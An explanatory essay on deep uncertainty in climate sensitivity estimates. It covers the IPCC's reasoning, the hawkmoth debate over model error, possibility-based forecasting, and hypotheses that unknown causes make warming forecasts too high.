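The IPCC followed a similar approach in 2021 and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. In section 7.5.5 of its report, it considered whether to widen these ranges for deep uncertainty, which it equated with unknown unknowns. It accepted that each line of evidence could mislead, because estimates of feedbacks might be biased, pattern effects and aerosol cooling might be large, and the evidence about past climates is indirect. It had already widened the ranges for individual lines of evidence to reflect this.

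They did not widen the combined range again, because they thought it improbable that all the lines of evidence were biased together and the result did not depend heavily on any one of them. They concluded that deep uncertainty "is not considered as necessary" to frame the combined estimate.

How reassuring this is depends on what "improbable" means. If each of the three lines of evidence has a 10% chance of a serious bias that hides a high climate sensitivity, and the biases are independent, the chance that all three are wrong in this way is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If there is also a 2% chance of a single mistake that would bias all three, the total becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times as high.

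The 2% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. But 2% and 0.1% both count as improbable, so the IPCC's statement is compatible with either. The difference matters little for a 90% range, which already leaves a 10% chance of being wrong, but it matters a great deal for showing that the risk of extreme warming is below 1 in 1,000.

### What could mislead every line at once

Climate models are an obvious possible source of shared error, because researchers use them to interpret all three lines of evidence. Modellers also know how much the planet has warmed and may have discarded models that disagreed. Sherwood and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by checking the main feedbacks against observations and by using estimates of aerosol forcing that don't rely on the measured warming. They add that the lines depend on different parts of the models. For example, how ocean temperatures respond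 in one region has little to do with how clouds respond to the global average temperature.

An error shared by two lines of evidence can also partly cancel out when they are combined. Suppose scientists overestimate how strongly particles in the air cool the planet. They would think greenhouse gases had to overcome more cooling than they really did, and so would overestimate climate sensitivity from modern warming. But ice-age air was full of dust, and overestimating its cooling effect would make the ice-age forcing look too strong and the sensitivity estimated from it too low.

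The pattern effect worried the group more. Both the physical evidence and the correction to the measured warming rely on the assumption that the ocean will eventually warm fairly evenly, as models predict. If the uneven pattern is instead a lasting response to carbon dioxide that the models lack, both lines of evidence overestimate the sensitivity for the same reason, and there will be less warming than they imply.

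The group estimated the effect of the shared error by splitting the error in each line of evidence into a shared part and a separate part. Without the evidence from past climates, the 90% range was 2.2 to 6.9°C if the errors were fully independent and 2.1 to 7.4°C if they included the shared part. The range changed little because the separate errors are much larger. A shared cause of error would therefore have to be large to undermine the combined estimate.

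The 2020 calculation didn't include pattern effects in past climates, because the group had too little information about them. In 2024 the climate scientist Vincent Cooper and colleagues estimated one for the ice age. They found that the pattern of cooling around the ice sheets had made the planet respond more strongly than it would to carbon dioxide alone. Accounting for this lowered the combined estimate of sensitivity to 2.9°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5°C. For this reason, *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, compares maps of past temperature changes instead of relying only on global averages.

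The pattern effect now bears on all three lines of evidence. It raises the estimate from modern warming and lowers the one from the ice age. If models exaggerate how clouds respond to patterns, the resulting errors in the two estimates would again tend to cancel. Still, the correction shows that even a very thorough assessment can miss a consideration that shifts the result within four years. Cooke and Wielicki (2018), in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, warn more generally that simple rules for combining such evidence easily mislead people.

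Sherwood and colleagues also considered shared causes that nobody has proposed. They found these hard to analyse without a concrete example, but argued that only clouds seem physically able to produce a very large unexpected feedback. Such a feedback should have shown up in the measured warming or in past climates, unless a second, unrelated surprise hid it. They allow for that coincidence by treating the lines of evidence as independent. Other omissions, such as widespread forest loss, might escape detection but seem too small to change the result much.

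The claim about clouds is an argument by elimination, the kind of reasoning Stanford distrusts. The claim about hidden surprises is stronger because it doesn't need a complete list of possible feedbacks, but it assumes that any undiscovered feedback was already active in the climates scientists have studied.

### Disputes about the range since 2020

The most direct challenge to the 2020 estimate came from the independent researcher Nicholas Lewis. His 2022 paper used the same general approach with different data and statistical methods, and obtained a median of 2.2°C and a 66% range of 1.8 to 2.7°C. *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025) recounts that a 2025 report for the US Energy Department cited his criticisms of the 2020 work, including that it made mistakes in method, used outdated inputs and relied on subjective starting assumptions. *Addressing misconceptions about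 Climate Sensitivity research* (2025), which defends Lewis's paper, adds that the 2020 work used the wrong kind of estimate for the forcing from carbon dioxide.

Lewis's 66% range overlaps the group's only between 2.6 and 2.7°C. His median is below 2.3°C, the lowest value that the group's robustness tests allowed for that range. So experts who start from much the same evidence can disagree by more than those tests suggest. But Lewis gives no support to fears of a hidden amplifying effect, because his upper 95% limit is 3.2°C, which excludes high sensitivities more firmly than the group does.

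Some newer evidence, however, suggests more warming than the IPCC estimated. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* reports a 2026 study by Gyuleva and colleagues, who selected the models that best matched both recent temperatures and the trend in the energy imbalance. They estimated that if carbon dioxide rose steadily, the world would have warmed by 2.25°C when the concentration doubled, compared with the IPCC's estimate of 1.8°C. Gyuleva said the result needs confirmation from other sources, and Sherwood called it plausible. Another 2026 estimate, which includes the record warmth of 2023 and 2024, is still about 1.8°C.

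Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, reached a less alarming conclusion from measurements of ice in clouds. Estimates have not converged on a new value, and the IPCC's 2021 range remains its latest.

### What a limit on sensitivity can show

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours published an article arguing that climate change is very unlikely to end civilisation. Its author wrote that the IPCC's report gives no reason to expect this, and claimed to have allowed for unknown unknowns. A reader objected that nobody can account for an unknown unknown, except perhaps by trusting the report less.

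The author replied that people do know some things about feedbacks they haven't identified. At the least, such feedbacks can't cool the Earth below absolute zero or make it hotter than the sun. Physics, measured warming and past climates narrow the possibilities much further, and the IPCC had combined all three. The author added that an effect for which there is no evidence is unlikely to exist.

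After reading section 7.5.5, the reader accepted much of this but thought the article claimed too much. The IPCC had said only that it didn't need to add deep uncertainty to its combined estimate of climate sensitivity. It had not said this about the whole report, or about how warming would affect societies. The reader agreed that a catastrophe caused directly by climate change is extremely unlikely, but thought unknown unknowns should make people less sure of that, much as Ord argues. Another commenter pointed out that the IPCC summarises existing research, and that very few researchers have studied whether climate change could end civilisation.

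The critics are right that a limit on climate sensitivity does not limit the harm that warming does. The author's first reply still answers the original objection, since evidence about a total can limit the size of a feedback that nobody has identified. But this works only where someone has measured the total, and there is no comparable record of how industrial societies respond to several degrees of warming.

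### Effects that appear only in a warmer world

Evidence from the past can't reveal a feedback that was inactive at the time. *Climate Response and Sensitivity* (Bastiaansen, Ashwin and von der Heydt, 2022) shows how such a feedback could go undetected even in a long simulation. Modellers usually estimate a model's sensitivity by suddenly quadrupling the carbon dioxide and running the model for 150 years. They plot the energy imbalance against the warming, fit a straight line and extend it to the point where the imbalance is zero.

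The line can fit those 150 years very well and still end at the wrong temperature. In the simple climate models that Bastiaansen and colleagues studied, the temperature can appear to settle while some slower part of the system keeps changing. When that part crosses a threshold, it sets off a fast feedback and the temperature jumps. They call this a late tipping point. It can come after an arbitrarily long quiet period, so no fixed length of simulation is guaranteed to show it.

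Climate tipping points may come with little warning. *Extreme sensitivity and climate tipping points* (2019) describes a simple model in which rapid changes in carbon dioxide led to tipping points that were barely detectable beforehand in one standard statistical indicator.

Nobody knows how likely such a jump is in the real climate. Bastiaansen said in Advanced Science News' *Global heating may be fast and sudden* (2023) that scientists lack the right models to find out. Trude Storelvmo, a climate scientist not involved in the research, said in the same article that critics could call the simple models too simple, but could equally suspect that modellers have built the complex ones to behave smoothly.

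Longer runs of the complex models are somewhat reassuring. Sherwood and colleagues estimate from simulations of more than 1,000 years that the final warming from one doubling of carbon dioxide is about 6% higher than the 150-year method gives, with a margin of error of 20%. A jump that comes after several thousand years would also not affect a forecast for 2100. The greater concern for this century is a fast feedback that begins above a certain temperature or carbon dioxide level, as in the simulated break-up of cloud decks.

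Past warm climates are the best evidence about such thresholds. The Pliocene climate had thousands of years to settle at about 3°C above the pre-industrial temperature, so it should include any feedback that switches on below that level. The Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a burst of warming about 56 million years ago, provides evidence for hotter conditions. Carbon dioxide rose from around 900 to 2,400 ppm, and an already hot planet warmed by about 5°C. These figures imply a sensitivity of only about 2°C.

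During this event, carbon dioxide passed 1,200 ppm, the simulated threshold for the break-up of cloud decks, yet total warming was well short of the 8°C that the break-up alone should have added. Either the simulations overestimate the effect, or the threshold was different in that climate, or the decks had already broken up before the event began.

Sherwood and colleagues left this period out of their main calculation because they had little basis for judging how its feedbacks differed from today's. *Proxy evidence for state-dependence of climate sensitivity in the Eocene greenhouse* (Anagnostou, John and colleagues, 2020) also provides evidence that hotter climates are more sensitive, since it found that sensitivity was higher in the warmest parts of the Eocene and fell as the planet cooled. The evidence therefore limits undiscovered feedbacks much more firmly for the first 3°C of warming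 than for any warming beyond that.

The ancient warming also probably took longer, at least 4,000 years, whereas people could cause several degrees of warming in two centuries. If a feedback depends on how fast the planet warms, it may not appear in records of even the hottest past climates.

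## The case against putting a single probability on the unknown

Ord and the IPCC disagree about how much room to leave for an undiscovered effect, but both rely on a probability that nobody has measured. For Ord, it is the chance of disaster if the standard analysis fails, and for the IPCC, it is the chance that all its lines of evidence are biased together. Some philosophers and statisticians who study climate models think forecasters should stop looking for such a number. They think the evidence supports a range of probabilities at best, and sometimes only the statement that something is possible.

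### Why a spread of models is not a probability

The share of climate models in which the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north, collapses is not the probability that it will collapse. Angevaare and Drijfhout (2026), in *Catalogue of strong nonlinear surprises in ocean, sea-ice, and atmospheric variables*, searched simulations from 54 models and found a collapse in nine of them, or 17%.

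A probability based on a set of climate models would be a fair estimate if someone had picked the models at random from all possible ones, as a pollster picks voters, and if the real climate were one more pick from the same pool. In practice, each modelling centre tries to build the best model it can, checks it against the same observations as the other centres, and borrows from their work.

The catalogue names 21 models in which a large part of the Arctic loses its sea ice all year round, and many of them are related. Three are versions of one Canadian model and three of one American model. Four are British models from the same family, and an Australian model uses that family's atmosphere component, so a mistake in that component could count five times.

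A Bayesian might answer that forecasters should give every possible model a probability and average the results. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, reply that nobody can define the set of all possible models, let alone find a non-arbitrary way to spread probability over it. It is also possible that none of the models scientists can build is accurate.

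### The fish pond and the hawkmoth

Frigg and colleagues go further and argue that even a nearly perfect model can produce badly wrong probabilities. Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. The density of fish, r, runs from 0 for an empty pond to 1 for a full one. A forecaster believes that next week's density will be:

4r(1 − r)

The true rule, in simplified form, is:

3.92r(1 − r) + 0.32[r(1 − r)]²

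The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 over one week. Starting from a density of 0.3, the forecaster's rule gives 0.840 after a week and the true rule gives 0.837. They give 0.022 and 0.025 respectively after four weeks, 0.45 and 0.35 after eight, and 0.04 and 0.35 after ten.

When this kind of divergence comes from imperfect measurements of the starting point (the butterfly effect), forecasters can deal with it by running an ensemble from many starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting points. Under the true rule, the runs spread out, but the probabilities remained a sound guide. Under the forecaster's rule, the probabilities were about right for four weeks. By week eight, the two sets of runs hardly overlapped, so the forecaster gave a very low probability to what actually happened.

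The team repeated the test with 2,048 randomly chosen sets of starting points. The two forecasts agreed at eight weeks in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the first test. Erica Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the better-known butterfly effect.

Even the four-week forecasts were costly to rely on. The team imagined a casino that used them to set its odds. The gamblers knew nothing the casino didn't, and each bet a tenth of their money every round on outcomes whose odds fell within a certain range. The team simulated 2,048 such casinos, each starting with £1 million. Most went bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last one failed after 40.

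Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to argue that the pond is not a special case. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations only slightly changes the paths it can follow. Mathematicians have proved that some systems cannot be approximated by any stable one. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should first show that the model is stable, but admit they have no rigorous proof that probabilities generally go wrong as they do in the pond.

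Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that this mathematics doesn't support the conclusion. A system fails the test for structural stability if every range of similar systems, however narrow, includes at least one that behaves in a qualitatively different way. The test doesn't show how many similar systems do so, how large the errors become or how fast they grow. With the butterfly effect, by contrast, almost all nearby starting points diverge at a rate that can be calculated. They add that astronomers predict the solar system very well despite its structural instability.

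They also object to the pond example itself. Densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, so the forecaster's rule is not reversible, and the usual definition of structural stability covers only reversible rules. They object mainly to the claim that the two rules are close. They prove that one can add any bounded function to the forecaster's rule and keep the one-week error as small as one likes by scaling that function down. The "close" rules therefore include some that diverge quickly from the forecaster's and others that never do. The pond example uses one that diverges, which is no reason to expect the errors in real climate models to behave the same way.

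Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural errors are sometimes serious. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, a European model accurately predicted its landfall, while an American one predicted that it would head out to sea. They also cite the ozone hole, which a model lacking the relevant chemical reactions would not have produced from any starting conditions. They want modellers to examine the evidence case by case.

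In *Climate modelling and structural stability* (2021), Lam finds that the two sides agree on more than they admit. Both think structural error can ruin a forecast, and they differ mainly over how often it does. Lam still thinks stability matters, because a model that behaves qualitatively differently from the climate can mislead even if nobody can calculate the size of the error. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith reject the criticisms, but their claim is conditional on a model being structurally unstable, which is extremely difficult to prove or disprove for a full climate model.

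The critics seem to be right that nobody has shown the pond to be typical. It is also a poor guide to global warming by 2100, because it concerns the exact density of fish in a particular week. By weeks 16 and 32 the two forecasts look alike again because both rules settle into similar long-run patterns, and forecasting average global temperature is more like forecasting those patterns. Frigg and colleagues answer that such agreement is not guaranteed, and that a climate under changing forcing has no fixed long-run pattern. Their argument is stronger against the British climate projections of 2009, which gave probabilities for details such as the temperature of central London's hottest day in 2080.

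The dispute is about small errors, but a missing process that begins only in a warmer world could cause a large one, a possibility Nabergall and colleagues mention themselves. The case against giving such a process a single probability is that nobody has a model of it or a record of how often it occurs.

### What a forecaster could say instead

In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate of global warming by the end of this century, under its intermediate emissions scenario, was 2.7°C above the late nineteenth century, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. If we read that range as part of an ordinary probability distribution, the chance of more than 3.5°C is about 5%.

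Leonard Smith, a statistician who worked on the pond example, proposes that forecasters publish, alongside such a range, the probability of a "big surprise", meaning that the model turns out to be badly misleading. They could put it at 10% without knowing what would go wrong or in which direction, but they could then no longer present the 5% as if it covered everything. The probability of a big surprise should be higher for London's hottest day than for the global average. It is still a single probability, but it concerns the failure of a model, so forecasters can compare it with how often similar models have failed.

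Smith's number can't be used to work out how likely warming is to pass 3.5°C if the model fails. A forecaster can leave that chance unspecified by giving an interval for the overall probability. If the chance after a failure could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall chance is between 4.5% (0.9 × 5%) and 14.5% (4.5% + 10%). The forecaster can report that interval and reject claims of 1% or 30%, but cannot call the midpoint the best estimate. This method works less well for rare disasters. If the calculated risk is 1 in 1,000, the interval runs from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 10, which is too wide to help a government much.

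Frigg and colleagues protect their casino in a similar way, by setting a floor under the probabilities it uses so that it never offers very long odds. With a floor of 0.2, an event with a 95% chance under the model still counts as 0.95, but its opposite counts as 0.2 instead of 0.05. The two add up to more than 1, so they are not probabilities. In the original test, seven of the nine gamblers made large profits. A floor of 0.05 left two of them winning, a floor of 0.1 left one, and a floor of 0.2 left none. Frigg and colleagues suggest using the size of the correction to measure how inadequate a model is.

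Other proposals give up probabilities altogether. The philosopher Gregor Betz asks scientists to separate what they have shown to be possible from what they have failed to rule out. Warming of 3°C by 2100 is consistent with what they know. They can rule out warming of less than 1°C, barring an outside shock such as a giant eruption, because the planet has already warmed by more than that and is still gaining energy. Warming of 4.5°C might be unsettled, neither shown to be possible nor ruled out. Under Betz's proposal, a forecaster could say so but couldn't call it "unlikely". Joel Katzav, another philosopher, wants forecasters to concentrate on real possibilities, meaning outcomes compatible with how the climate actually works, rather than on everything scientists don't know enough to exclude.

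Possibility theory adds numbers to such statements. Lawson (2024), in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, describes a scale from 0 for the impossible to 1 for the fully possible. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two values instead of their sum. A second measure, necessity, expresses how certain an outcome is:

necessity of A = 1 − possibility of not-A

Suppose a forecaster assigns a possibility of 1 to warming of up to 3.5°C, 0.3 to warming of 3.5 to 5°C, and 0.1 to anything higher. The possibility of passing 3.5°C is 0.3, and the necessity of staying below it is 0.7. Possibility is an upper limit on probability, so the chance of passing 3.5°C could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. A forecaster who knows nothing can give every outcome a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, which probabilities can't express because they have to add up to 1.

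Lawson uses the method to forecast winter ozone pollution in a basin in Utah, with rules from local experts about calm winds and deep snow. Forecasters can compare the results with observations each winter. Nobody can check the 0.3 in the warming example that way, and it is as much a matter of judgement as the probability it replaces.

A storyline is a physically consistent account of one way the future could unfold. In one storyline, clouds amplify warming strongly, forests release carbon, and the world is 4.5°C warmer by 2100. A city can test its flood defences against that storyline without knowing its probability. But the forecaster has no basis for saying that it is more likely than another, or that a handful of storylines covers everything that could happen. Storylines can also mislead, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable, even though each added detail makes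 it less probable.

### A catalogue of possible abrupt changes

Angevaare and Drijfhout compiled a large catalogue of possible climate changes without assigning probabilities to them. An algorithm searched 12 ocean, ice and air variables in simulations under five emissions scenarios. It looked for changes over at least a million square kilometres that were either abrupt, happening over about a decade, or slower but too large for the forcing alone to explain. Angevaare and Drijfhout call these changes "surprises", although a forecaster who has read the catalogue already knows they are possible. They found 73, counting each kind of change once for each model that showed it.

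| Change | Pace | Models | Median global warming when change is fastest (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Arctic areas become ice-free all year | Slower | 22 | 4 |
| Deep winter mixing collapses in the northern seas | Slower | 13 | 1.9 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation collapses | Slower | 9 | 2.1 |
| Deep winter mixing collapses around Antarctica | Slower | 5 | 1.3 |
| Tropical rain belt rearranges | Slower | 4 | 7 |
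| Currents around Antarctica strengthen | Slower | 4 | 9 |
| Southern Ocean climate becomes much wetter | Slower | 1 | 14 |
| Arctic sea ice shrinks | Abrupt | 7 | 1.7 |
| Antarctic sea ice shrinks | Abrupt | 4 | 2.5 |
| North Atlantic surface waters change as mixing weakens | Abrupt | 3 | 2.9 |
| North Atlantic Current shifts | Abrupt | 1 | 1.6 |

In two models the Atlantic overturning collapsed even under a low-emissions scenario, which Angevaare and Drijfhout call a new finding. The temperatures in the table apply only to simulations in which the change happened, so they don't indicate how likely the change is.

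Some entries probably reflect faults in the models. The shift in the tropical rain belt starts from a false pattern, common in climate models, in which the Pacific has two rain belts. Betz has warned that if a model contains assumptions known to be false, something that happens in it may not be possible in the real world. Other faults make a change less likely in the models than in the real world. The simulations leave out meltwater from Greenland, which would make it easier for the overturning to collapse.

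The count also depends on subjective criteria. A 2021 study identified abrupt changes in North Atlantic mixing in three models of the same generation, but Angevaare and Drijfhout don't count them as abrupt because those models show similar swings without any warming. A 2015 catalogue of older models listed only 37 cases, and Angevaare and Drijfhout can't tell how much of the increase comes from the models and how much from better detection.

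The greatest limitation of the search for finding unknown unknowns is that its criteria were designed partly to capture tipping points already described in the literature. An algorithm can also find only what the models can produce. A similar search of the 1984 ozone models would not have found the ozone hole.

### How the IPCC has taken up deep uncertainty

The IPCC's glossary defines deep uncertainty to include cases in which models or probabilities are unsettled, and cases in which experts or the people affected can't agree on how to value the outcomes.

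*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) recounts how the idea gradually entered the IPCC's work. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expressed confidence that research would reduce the uncertainties. In its second, in 1995, it acknowledged that the climate might produce surprises that make some predictions inherently unreliable. When the IPCC published new emissions scenarios in 2000, others pressed the scenario writers to say which was most likely, but they refused, arguing that probabilities would be misleading for something that depends on how societies and technology respond. They had begun with written storylines and had six modelling teams turn them into numbers.

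By 2021 the IPCC was applying the idea to physical processes too. In its report that year, it gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. Without assigning a probability, it added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. The IPCC did not cite such uncertainty to widen its range for climate sensitivity. The two decisions are compatible because several lines of evidence narrow estimates of the planet's total response to carbon dioxide, whereas scientists have much less evidence about how fast an ice sheet can collapse.

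### Does every decision imply a probability?

Bayesians object that people who refuse to state a probability reveal one when they act. Suppose a barrier would prevent £100 million of damage if warming passes 3.5°C. If a city that cares only about expected costs pays £3 million for the barrier, it is acting as if the chance of passing 3.5°C is at least 3%.

But that decision shows only that the city puts the chance above 3%, and the whole interval from 4.5 to 14.5% is above 3%. If the barrier cost £20 million, the chance would have to be 20% to justify it, and the whole interval is below that. The city can make both decisions without a single number. At £10 million, the threshold is 10%, which falls inside the interval. The city must still choose, so it needs a decision rule that works without a single probability.

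The objection can also be put in terms of bets. In a standard argument for probabilities, anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Frigg and colleagues reply that casinos avoid this by not offering to take both sides of a bet at the same price. A forecaster could likewise pay up to 4.5p for a ticket that returns £1 if warming passes 3.5°C, but sell one only for 14.5p or more. The philosopher Jon Williamson responds that people forced to buy and sell at one price would name one, and that this price plausibly measures how strongly they believe something. But two careful forecasters with the same evidence might name 5p and 14p, and a reader who saw only one price wouldn't know that the evidence didn't settle the choice between them.

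Scientists can also assess uncertainty without putting a number on it. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, compare early measurements of the speed of light. Hippolyte Fizeau gave no margin of error in 1849, but he repeated the measurement 28 times and checked that the result held when he changed the apparatus. In 1876 Alfred Cornu, using the same method, reported 300,400 kilometres per second, give or take 300. That margin was the precision he had aimed for, and he adopted it after arguing that each source of error was small enough to achieve it. The modern value is about 600 kilometres per second lower, a difference of twice his margin.

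### Do possibility statements exclude enough?

Another objection is that almost anything is possible, so a list of possibilities gives a government very little information. Betz and Katzav can answer that their tests exclude a good deal, since scientists must show that a possibility fits what they know before presenting it as established. Scientists can also use physics and evidence from past climates to refute possibilities outright.

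But their approach handles weaker evidence badly. Neither the ice age nor the Pliocene refutes a climate sensitivity of 6°C, so someone who asks only whether a value has been refuted would still count it as possible. Sherwood and his colleagues calculated a score of 0.35 for 6°C from the ice-age evidence, and multiplying this by the Pliocene score reduced it to 0.14. Possibility theory often takes the lower of two scores instead, which would leave 6°C at 0.35. A forecaster who refuses to use probabilities for climate sensitivity therefore throws away information. The forecaster would lose much less by refusing to put a number on the collapse of civilisation, because Ord's and Halstead's estimates differ a hundredfold and there are no comparable measurements to combine.

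## The case that unknown causes make the warming forecasts too high

Some scientists agree that climate forecasts leave out important effects but think including them would lower the forecasts. If an unknown natural cause in the sun or the ocean produced part of the warming so far, greenhouse gases produced less of it than scientists think, and further emissions will cause less warming than forecast. An undiscovered stabilising feedback would also make the forecasts too high, because any forcing would warm the planet less than scientists calculate.

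The climate sensitivity estimated from measured warming would be too high if a hidden cause had contributed to that warming. Sherwood and colleagues' figures (1.03°C of warming, 1.83 W/m² of forcing and a 0.6 W/m² rise in the energy imbalance) gave a sensitivity of roughly 3.3°C. If an unidentified cause had added another 0.5 W/m² of forcing, the sensitivity would be 4.0 × 1.03/(2.33 − 0.6), or 2.4°C.

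The best-known scientists who hold this position accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and dispute how much.

### The cloud iris

Tropical thunderstorms carry moist air upwards. Some of the water freezes and spreads out in high sheets of cirrus cloud called anvils. Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that these sheets shrink as the sea warms, because more of the water falls as rain and less is left to form ice. More heat would then escape to space through the clear, dry air between storms. Lindzen compared this to the iris of an eye, which adjusts to changes in light.

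Lindzen, Chou and Hou (2001), in *Does the Earth Have an Adaptive Infrared Iris?*, looked for the effect in 20 months of satellite images of the western Pacific. The area of high cloud, relative to the area of storm cloud, fell by about 22% for each degree of warming in the water below the clouds. To estimate the effect on climate sensitivity, they used this formula:

sensitivity = 1.2/(1 − f)

Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.2°C of warming. With feedbacks, the warming, called the climate sensitivity, is 1.2/(1 − f), where f is positive if feedbacks amplify warming and negative if they reduce it. Climate models of the time had values of f from 0.2 to 0.7, which give sensitivities of 1.5 to 4°C. Lindzen and colleagues estimated that the iris effect would add −1.1 to f if the humid area shrinks in step with the clouds. Adding that to 0.7 gives −0.4, which lowers the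 sensitivity from 4°C to less than 0.9°C. When they included weaker versions of the effect, their range was 0.64 to 1.6°C. They called the results "tentative at best".

The main difficulty is that anvils also reflect sunlight. McKim, Bony and Dufresne (2024), in *Weak anvil cloud area feedback suggested by physical and observational constraints*, estimated that anvils trap 24 W/m² of heat, averaged over the tropics, and reflect 26 W/m² of sunlight. Because the two effects nearly cancel, losing some of these clouds changes the energy budget very little. McKim and colleagues estimated that the anvils' area shrinks by about 4% per degree, and that their net effect, allowing for overlap with lower clouds, is about −1 W/m². The tropics cover half the globe in their calculation, so the feedback is:

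½ × (−0.04) × (−1) = 0.02 W/m² per degree

The margin of error is 0.07. A feedback of −0.4, which could help bring the sensitivity below 1.5°C, would require the area to change by around 50% per degree.

Lindzen and Choi reply in *The Iris Effect* (2021) that satellites and models now clearly show the clouds shrinking, and that the dispute is about how the clouds affect radiation. This shrinkage matters most if the clouds that disappear are thin enough to let sunlight through but thick enough to trap heat. Lindzen and Choi think current models often make these clouds too opaque to sunlight.

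Newer work has also weakened the case for the shrinkage. One explanation is that anvils rise into more stable air as the climate warms, which should reduce the outflow of air that feeds them. *Reconciling the Lack of a Robust Anvil Cloud Amount Response to Warming* (McGraw, Gasparini and colleagues, 2026) shows that the air there is more stable mainly because it is thinner, and that this does not weaken the outflow. The paper compares tropical storms over water at about 22°C and 32°C in six detailed models. At most heights, anvil cloud decreased by more than 1% per degree of warming in only two or three of the models, but the area under the thicker anvil cloud shrank in all six.

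Thinner clouds could also increase warming, because they reflect less sunlight. Sokol, Wall and Hartmann (2024), in *Anvil cloud thinning in high-resolution models implies greater climate sensitivity*, argue that this is the more likely result. McKim and colleagues consider the change in the clouds' brightness much less certain than the change in their area. The iris has therefore become a known unknown. Sherwood and colleagues had already included an anvil feedback of −0.2 ± 0.2 W/m² per degree in their estimate, so subtracting the iris effect from that estimate would partly count it twice.

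### Cosmic rays

The Danish physicist Henrik Svensmark proposes a hidden cause of warming. Cosmic rays, fast particles from outside the solar system, knock electrons off molecules in the air. The resulting ions help tiny particles form and grow until water can condense on them and make cloud droplets. When the sun is active, its magnetic field keeps more cosmic rays away from the Earth. Svensmark thinks fewer low clouds then form, so more sunlight reaches the surface. A 2006 press release about his experiments, quoted by a reader on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2006), said that the sun's magnetic field had more than doubled during the twentieth century and that the resulting loss of cloud "may be a significant factor" in that century's warming.

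Laboratory experiments support part of the mechanism. For *Increased ionization supports growth of aerosols into cloud condensation nuclei* (2017), Svensmark, Enghoff and colleagues filled a steel chamber with air and sulfuric acid vapour and used gamma rays to vary the number of ions. In 11 runs lasting 3,100 hours in total, aerosol particles grew slightly faster when there were more ions, as the team had calculated. The difference was less than 1%, partly because the chamber held at least 20 times as much acid vapour as typical air. The team calculates that ions could add several per cent to particle growth in the atmosphere.

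But the particles in the experiment grew to only about 20 nanometres, and cloud droplets need particles of at least 50 to 100 nanometres to form. Svensmark and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier computer models, too few extra particles survived to that size to affect clouds, but they argue that those models left out the faster growth.

If cosmic rays strongly affect clouds, cloud cover should follow them through the sun's 11-year cycle. In *Testing the proposed causal link between cosmic rays and cloud cover*, Sloan and Wolfendale (2008) found no evidence of this in the one cycle they examined. They concluded with 95% confidence that cosmic rays caused less than 23% of the change in cloud cover. According to *The evidence for and against astronomical impacts on climate change* (2009), clouds before 1994 changed six months after the cosmic rays did, although the mechanism should take little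 more than a day. Data for 1992 to 2003 showed no correlation between cosmic rays and total cloud cover.

The long-term trend is a bigger problem. If cosmic rays explained the rapid recent warming, fewer should have reached the Earth. But Skeptical Science's *What's the link between cosmic rays and climate change?* reports that cosmic ray counts have risen over the past 50 years, which on Svensmark's theory should have cooled the planet. The 2009 review cites an upper limit of 14% on cosmic rays' direct contribution to warming since 1956, and *Cosmic Rays and Global Warming* (2007) gives a limit of 2% for the previous 35 years.

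Svensmark, who argues that cosmic rays influence the climate, said in a 2018 interview quoted by DeSmog that carbon dioxide clearly affects it too, but that the climate is probably less sensitive to carbon dioxide than the models imply. If a hidden cause had supplied 14% of all the forcing since the nineteenth century, the sensitivity calculated from measured warming would be 2.7°C instead of 3.3°C. That would be a useful correction to the forecast, but greenhouse gases would still be the main cause of warming.

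### Natural variability

Judith Curry, a climatologist formerly at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that slow natural fluctuations in the climate could have produced much of the recent warming. In a 2011 paper on what they called the "uncertainty monster", she and Peter Webster criticised the IPCC for overconfidence about the causes of that warming. In 2014 Curry suggested that people and nature might each have caused about half of the warming since 1950. The IPCC had called it extremely likely that people caused more than half.

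Curry questions how scientists estimate natural variability. Some ocean fluctuations seem to last 60 years or more, so temperature records cover only two or three of them. Scientists therefore rely partly on climate models to estimate how large these fluctuations can be. If the models underestimate their size, scientists will attribute too much warming to people. Curry also sees a risk of circular reasoning, because modellers know the temperature record when they build and adjust their models.

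In 2013, Marcia Wyatt and Curry proposed a more specific version of Curry's idea, in which a slow signal passes through the oceans, sea ice and atmosphere like a wave through a stadium crowd. They thought this signal helped explain why surface warming had slowed since the late 1990s, and Wyatt said the slowdown could last into the 2030s. But 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new temperature record, and 2023 and 2024 were hotter still. These years are strong evidence against that forecast, but not against Curry's general point that the observational records are short.

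The energy budget provides a test that does not depend on knowing the length of any cycle. Suppose the climate had warmed by 1.03°C with no forcing. With a net feedback of −1.16 W/m² per °C, the imbalance would have changed by about −1.2 W/m², and the planet would be losing heat. Instead, the imbalance rose, and most of the extra energy went into the ocean. The ocean can't have warmed the surface by giving up its own heat while it was gaining heat overall.

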